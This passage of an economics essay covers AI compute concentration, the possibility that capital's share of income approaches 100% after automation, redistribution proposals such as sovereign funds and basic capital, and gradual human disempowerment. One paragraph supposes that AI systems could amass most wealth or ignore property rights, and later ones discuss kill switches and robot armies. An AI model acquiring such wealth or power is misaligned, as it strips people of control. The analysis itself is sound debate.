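| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million of the 16 million, or 38%. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open models and other kinds of AI.

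The leading developers' share of the world's computing power could rise quickly. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and keep growing that much faster than the world, they will have 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Continuing to grow fourfold a year would require AI investment to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

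Even if AI developers used a large share of data center capacity, its owners would also profit by charging them rent. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for data center capacity, so xAI profits from Anthropic's success. A projection should report who owns the capacity separately from who uses it, because an owner can raise the rent or decline to renew the lease.

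### Concentration among developers, and open models

Competition authorities measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal companies score 2,500, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this measure to each stage of AI production.

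| Stage | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

The first figure is what the index would be if about nine developers had equal shares. But it comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between AI models. The data leave out companies that buy everything directly from a developer such as Anthropic, so the index probably understates how concentrated developers' revenue is.

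The number of developers could also shrink. According to Akimitsu's summary, the economists Korinek and Vipra showed in 2025 that economies of scale and scope in computing, data and talent push the market for models toward a few large companies. A company that spends $1 billion on training has to recover $10 from each customer if it has 100 million customers, or $100 if it has 10 million, so a company with more customers can charge less.

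Open models are the main counterweight, because anyone with enough chips can run them. Chinese open models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. But Nishball and colleagues found that the cheap Kimi K2.6 put very little pressure on the price of Anthropic's best models, because customers still got better work from Anthropic's. Open models therefore limit what developers can charge for last year's abilities more than for this year's. People without chips benefit only by paying less to rent models.

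Many people could have access to agents even if few people owned them. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) argues that cheap agents would let more people start businesses, but concedes that established firms could capture most of the gains. In June 2026, firms in the top tenth by use produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI has a financial interest in arguing for broad access because it profits when more people buy its agents. People also need access to good agents, since those with weaker ones got worse prices in Anthropic's trading experiment.

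Ownership also affects how income is divided between countries. Of the 164 leading models that Akimitsu counted for 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 and American ones 68. A country with neither developers nor data centers could have millions of agents at work while most of the income from them went abroad.

### Why most income could go to capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all work, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital such as chips, robots and factories.

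As long as machines need people to operate them, each additional machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Capital's share of income in developed countries has therefore stayed between 20% and 40%. If robots can operate the machines, that limit disappears and capital's share rises toward 100%, as it does in Restrepo's model. Total wages need not fall, however.

The distribution of income would then follow the distribution of wealth, which is far less equal. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. If everyone's wealth earned the same return and nobody earned wages, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country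 is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

The result could be even more unequal, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and a modest house doesn't help build robots. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Many of the fastest-growing companies are also private, so only large investors can buy into them.

Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 20% a year and saves 80% of that, while another has $100,000, earns 15% and saves 30%. The first fortune grows by 16% a year and the second by 4.5%. After 20 years the first is about 800 times as large as the second, up from 100 times at the start. Today the second family's children could narrow the gap by working, but they could not if labor earned almost nothing.

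### Replies to the argument

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. That would require capital to keep accumulating forever, so investors would always have to earn enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. If chips lose 30% of their value each year because better ones appear, and savers want a 3% return, each dollar of chips has to earn at least 33 cents a year. If returns ever fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

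This objection is strongest for slow-growing economies. To grow by 30% a year through reinvestment while losing 30% of its capital to depreciation, an economy has to produce more than 60 cents a year per dollar of capital. If most of that goes to capital, investors easily earn the 33 cents. A forecaster who projects sustained explosive growth therefore can't also rely on low returns to protect labor's share. Even a 70% share for capital would be about twice what it has usually received.

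Another reply is that people will keep paying for work done by humans. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift toward teaching, care, hospitality and crafts, where the human is part of what the customer wants. Agriculture employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today, because people spent their extra income on other things. In one experiment, exclusivity raised the value of human-made art prints by 44% but AI-generated ones by only 21%. Imas thinks labor's share of income may fall but will remain substantial.

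Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, shows how this could happen. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But if L stays at 1 while K grows, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 12% when K is 2 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that more of them are worth almost nothing.

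Trammell still expects labor's share to fall toward zero. Beaches, land and historical artifacts would stay scarce too, and their owners would receive part of the spending. Countries and companies may keep buying more weapons and legal services because their rivals do. Human services also take up customers' time, and customers may prefer to spend it on much better machine-made entertainment. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of GDP, so these services would have to grow enormously to replace other wages. If they did, a few star performers might receive much of the money.

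Abundance could also make capital cheap. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) describes a thought experiment, not a prediction, in which machines that replace people become as plentiful as air, so nobody pays for them and capital's share of income falls to zero. This scenario is hard to reconcile with very fast growth, because investors would stop building machines long before they became free.

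In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel assume people will still own the capital. The AI systems that invest best could accumulate most of the wealth if AI systems can own assets. Even if they can't, governments or AI systems with enough power might ignore existing property rights. This makes any forecast of who will be rich in a century doubtful, but it matters less for the next few years, when human shareholders still own the companies.

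### Proposals for sharing the income

Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* divides American proposals into two groups. Some would tax the income after companies earn it, and others would give the public a share of ownership beforehand. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, has proposed a public fund that would hold stock in AI companies. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, think there are better ways to reach the plan's goals, though they don't oppose it outright.

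*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders such proposals by how much control people get over the capital. The last column of the table shows how each proposal would be affected by growth of 30% a year, which makes output almost fourteen times as large in a decade.

| Proposal | Who controls the capital | Effect of very fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Gifts keep up only if the owners choose to give more |
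| Universal basic income: cash for everyone | Private owners, whom voters can tax and regulate | A fixed sum becomes trivial, but a fixed share of output grows with the economy |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares | The state, as shareholder and lawmaker | Dividends keep up only if the fund also owns new companies |
| Universal basic capital: each citizen owns shares | Citizens, as shareholders | People who sell early miss most of the growth |
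| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, who can also shut machines down | New machines need switches too, or the old switches soon control very little |

Another option is universal basic services, under which the state provides necessities such as food and housing. This would give citizens no more control over the capital than a basic income would.

Suppose output per person is $80,000 and the law grants everyone $8,000 a year. After ten years of 30% annual growth, output per person is $1.1 million. A payment fixed at $8,000 would then be less than 1% of output per person, while one set at 10% would be about $110,000. A public fund's share of the economy can also shrink. If the fund owns a tenth of every company today, and companies founded later produce half of the output in ten years, its share of the total falls to 5% unless it buys into the new companies.

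Trammell and Ho offer kill switches as an extreme illustration. A citizen with a switch could stop a machine, much as workers can stop production by striking. They acknowledge that devices able to destroy critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. Machines fitted with switches today would also make up only about 7% of the stock after ten years of growth this fast, even if none wore out.

Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why the state might give people capital instead of giving them cash and letting them buy shares. People might save too little, widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

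Fast growth also makes taxes easier to escape. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the country with the lower tax will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a progressive tax on capital, though they expect agreement to become harder. A tax on land and other natural resources would not drive them abroad, but they account for only about 5% of world income.

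Albrecht replies that investors can also avoid a worldwide tax by investing less. If they require a 3% return after tax and the government takes half, a machine has to earn 6% before anyone will build it. Companies then build fewer machines and workers earn less. The objection is serious while wages still matter, but it weakens as wages become a negligible share of income. A flat tax on consumption would avoid the problem because it doesn't penalize saving, but it would leave ownership as concentrated as before.

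### Losing influence without a coup

Redistribution depends on a government that still wants to redistribute. In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and others used the term "gradual disempowerment" for the prospect that people lose influence step by step without anyone seizing power. Trammell and Ho make a closely related argument about work. After the Industrial Revolution, factory owners and governments needed large numbers of educated workers, who lived close together and could strike. That may be part of why democracy and the welfare state spread. If agents and robots do the work, strikes don't hurt employers, and governments can collect their revenue from a few companies.

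Halden replaces its claims staff with agents because they cost less, and the tax office and the army do the same. Each decision can make sense to whoever makes it, without any hostility, but it leaves the public with one fewer way to make others listen.

Trammell and Ho think the argument may be too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labor employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. But most voters who pay for pensions expect to receive one, and most pensioners once worked, so this is weaker evidence about a country where nobody works.

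Trammell and Patel suggest that the ability to cause damage is also a source of power, and that it may remain widespread after labor has lost its value. They hope societies can deliberately preserve enough shared power to give everyone a say, much as people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit. Mowshowitz reports Kulveit's reply that people's share of useful capacity for violence would also fall to zero, so their threats would stop working and they would then lose control of the state. This reply would be hard to dismiss if a small group commanded an army of robots.

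Sharing income would at least become cheap, because once output is fourteen times as large, 7% of it would give everyone today's average income. Mowshowitz expects most small groups in control to share some of the wealth but keep the power. People could therefore continue to receive payments long after they had lost any means of insisting on them.

Whether a right to income lasts may depend on when people obtain it. While companies still need employees and governments still need taxes on wages, voters can bargain for shares, seats on the boards of public funds, or payments tied to output. Warning signs that voters are losing this bargaining power would include strikes that no longer interrupt production and a government that gets a growing part of its revenue from a few AI companies while its citizens own little of them.
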